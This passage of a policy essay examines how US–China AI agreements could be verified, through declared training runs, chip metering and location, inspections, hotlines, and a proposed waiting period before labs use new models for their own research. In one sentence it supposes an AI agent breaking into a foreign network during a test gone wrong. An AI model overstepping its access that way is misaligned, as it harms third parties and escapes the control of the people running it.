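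For AI, the trade-off between verification and secrecy is severe, as Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone implies, and an inspector who sees a model's weights might copy them. The gain from cheating, G, could also be enormous. If superintelligence gave its owner lasting dominance, monitoring might not be able to offset the temptation to cheat. If the advantage comes gradually, G is modest and an agreement becomes possible.

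### A declared training run, step by step

Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size, but would accept no limits on AI. The purpose is to give warning, which is useful if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent and both want to avoid expensive emergency responses to surprises.

1. National law obliges laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
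2. A technical secretariat, run jointly, receives a narrow set of these records.
3. It compares them with inventories of chips and with other monitoring.
4. If something doesn't match, it asks for managed access, a visit under agreed restrictions.
5. The two governments have settled beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

Most of the risk of cheating comes from chips that were never entered in the inventory. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, less than half the number of chips that smugglers may have brought into China through Malaysia in one year. Those chips probably have many owners, but a secretariat without them in its inventory could not rule out a secret run.

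The other side would learn a good deal from the records that do arrive. The timing and length of runs show when a new model is due and whether an attempt failed. Comparing the number of operations with the finished model's ability shows how efficient the developer's methods are. The inventory would also give saboteurs a list of targets.

Daley mainly argues that solving one of these problems can aggravate another. Better analysis of the same data catches more violations but also reveals more secrets. If a government shares less data to protect its secrets, it leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more intrusive checks. He considers the nuclear precedent useful for method but not for strategy, because some arms agreements depended on rivals accepting parity, which they may never do in an AI race.

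Baker is more hopeful, arguing that with enough preparation the obstacles to verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Daley's agreement could be a weak first version of this kind. Because it only requires a declaration, a state gains less by cheating than it would under a cap, so the agreement can tolerate more doubt about compliance.

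### What the hardware can prove

If chips could report only how much they had computed, they would serve the same purpose for AI as the sensor did at the missile factory. Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms of this kind: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; power monitoring; customs data; visits to data centres; export controls |
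| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers; a chip registry; software that locates a chip |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip that count operations; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments enter their keys; chips that limit how many others they can work with |

Locating a chip is fairly simple. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers could narrow down the position and would cost an estimated total of under $1 million over several years.

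Proving what a chip did is much harder. In one scheme, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and hands over a short digital fingerprint of each saved version. An inspector can then repeat part of the training and check that it leads from one version to the next. Nobody has yet made this both secure and efficient for a frontier model, and the inspector's copy of the secret training data would be a target for theft.

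Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters on chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so if work began in 2026, enough chips would have them between about 2031 and 2034. Any fixed limit that governments set today would be badly out of date by then. Chip manufacturing may also have spread to more countries, in which case the few states that now dominate the supply chain could no longer insist on the meters.

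Ansari suggests holding the meters to the IAEA's standard, under which they need not be tamper-proof, but tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. A state can alter a few chips in a laboratory, but it could hardly do the same to tens of thousands. It could more easily plant a weakness at the factory, which gives China a reason to distrust meters on American-designed chips. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss secret progress, but they rest on the absence of working prototypes.

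Visits to data centres need no new technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That would settle most doubts about compliance, but it would expose nearly everything Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect. Inspection on the nuclear model therefore works only partly for AI, because inspectors can check declared data centres now but can't yet check what happens inside the chips without seeing secrets.

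### Hotlines, notification and shared safety methods

Some nuclear agreements required very little trust. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took up to half a day to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear detonation. Like the duty to report nuclear accidents, these measures can be applied to AI almost unchanged.

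A hotline would be useful if an AI agent broke into a foreign network during a test that went wrong. But a government can only report incidents it knows about, and a warning to Beijing that came as late as Anthropic's to the Philadelphia police would be useless. A promise to notify other states therefore depends on a domestic law requiring companies to notify their own government within hours or days.

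Sharing safety methods also passes the test. For example, a way to make models refuse questions about pathogens protects everyone and gives away little. But some safety methods would also speed up a rival's research, such as a way to keep automated researchers reliable for weeks at a time.

### The proposals to pace development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November, he proposed principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

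The most specific proposal is the speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Amodei compares this to a reactor's control rod, which slows a chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate how AI research might speed up if researchers had to wait before using new AI models. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model in the meantime. If research with the previous model runs at a fraction f of the speed it would with the new one, a wait of w days loses only (1 − f) × w days of progress. With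 f at 0.8, a 60-day wait loses 12 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day pledge hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants an international agreement because the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Even the 126 days would use up more than half of a lead of about seven months, unless China slowed down too.

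As a domestic rule, the wait depends on few of the properties that AI lacks. It needs a law that binds the companies and a definite day on which training ends, but not scarce chips, a visible test or a separate military use. The end date is open to dispute, because developers keep refining a model after its main training and could argue that a slightly improved version is not a new one. Evaluators inside the company could settle such disputes for an American regulator. They could also check that nobody was using the new model for research, which satellites and power meters cannot detect.

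A promise to Beijing to observe the same wait would be much harder to verify. The same chips run the same model whether it is answering customers or designing its successor, so counting operations would not distinguish the two. Chinese evaluators would need the access an employee has at Anthropic and OpenAI, and American evaluators would need the same at DeepSeek. That access would expose the research each government most wants to keep from the other.
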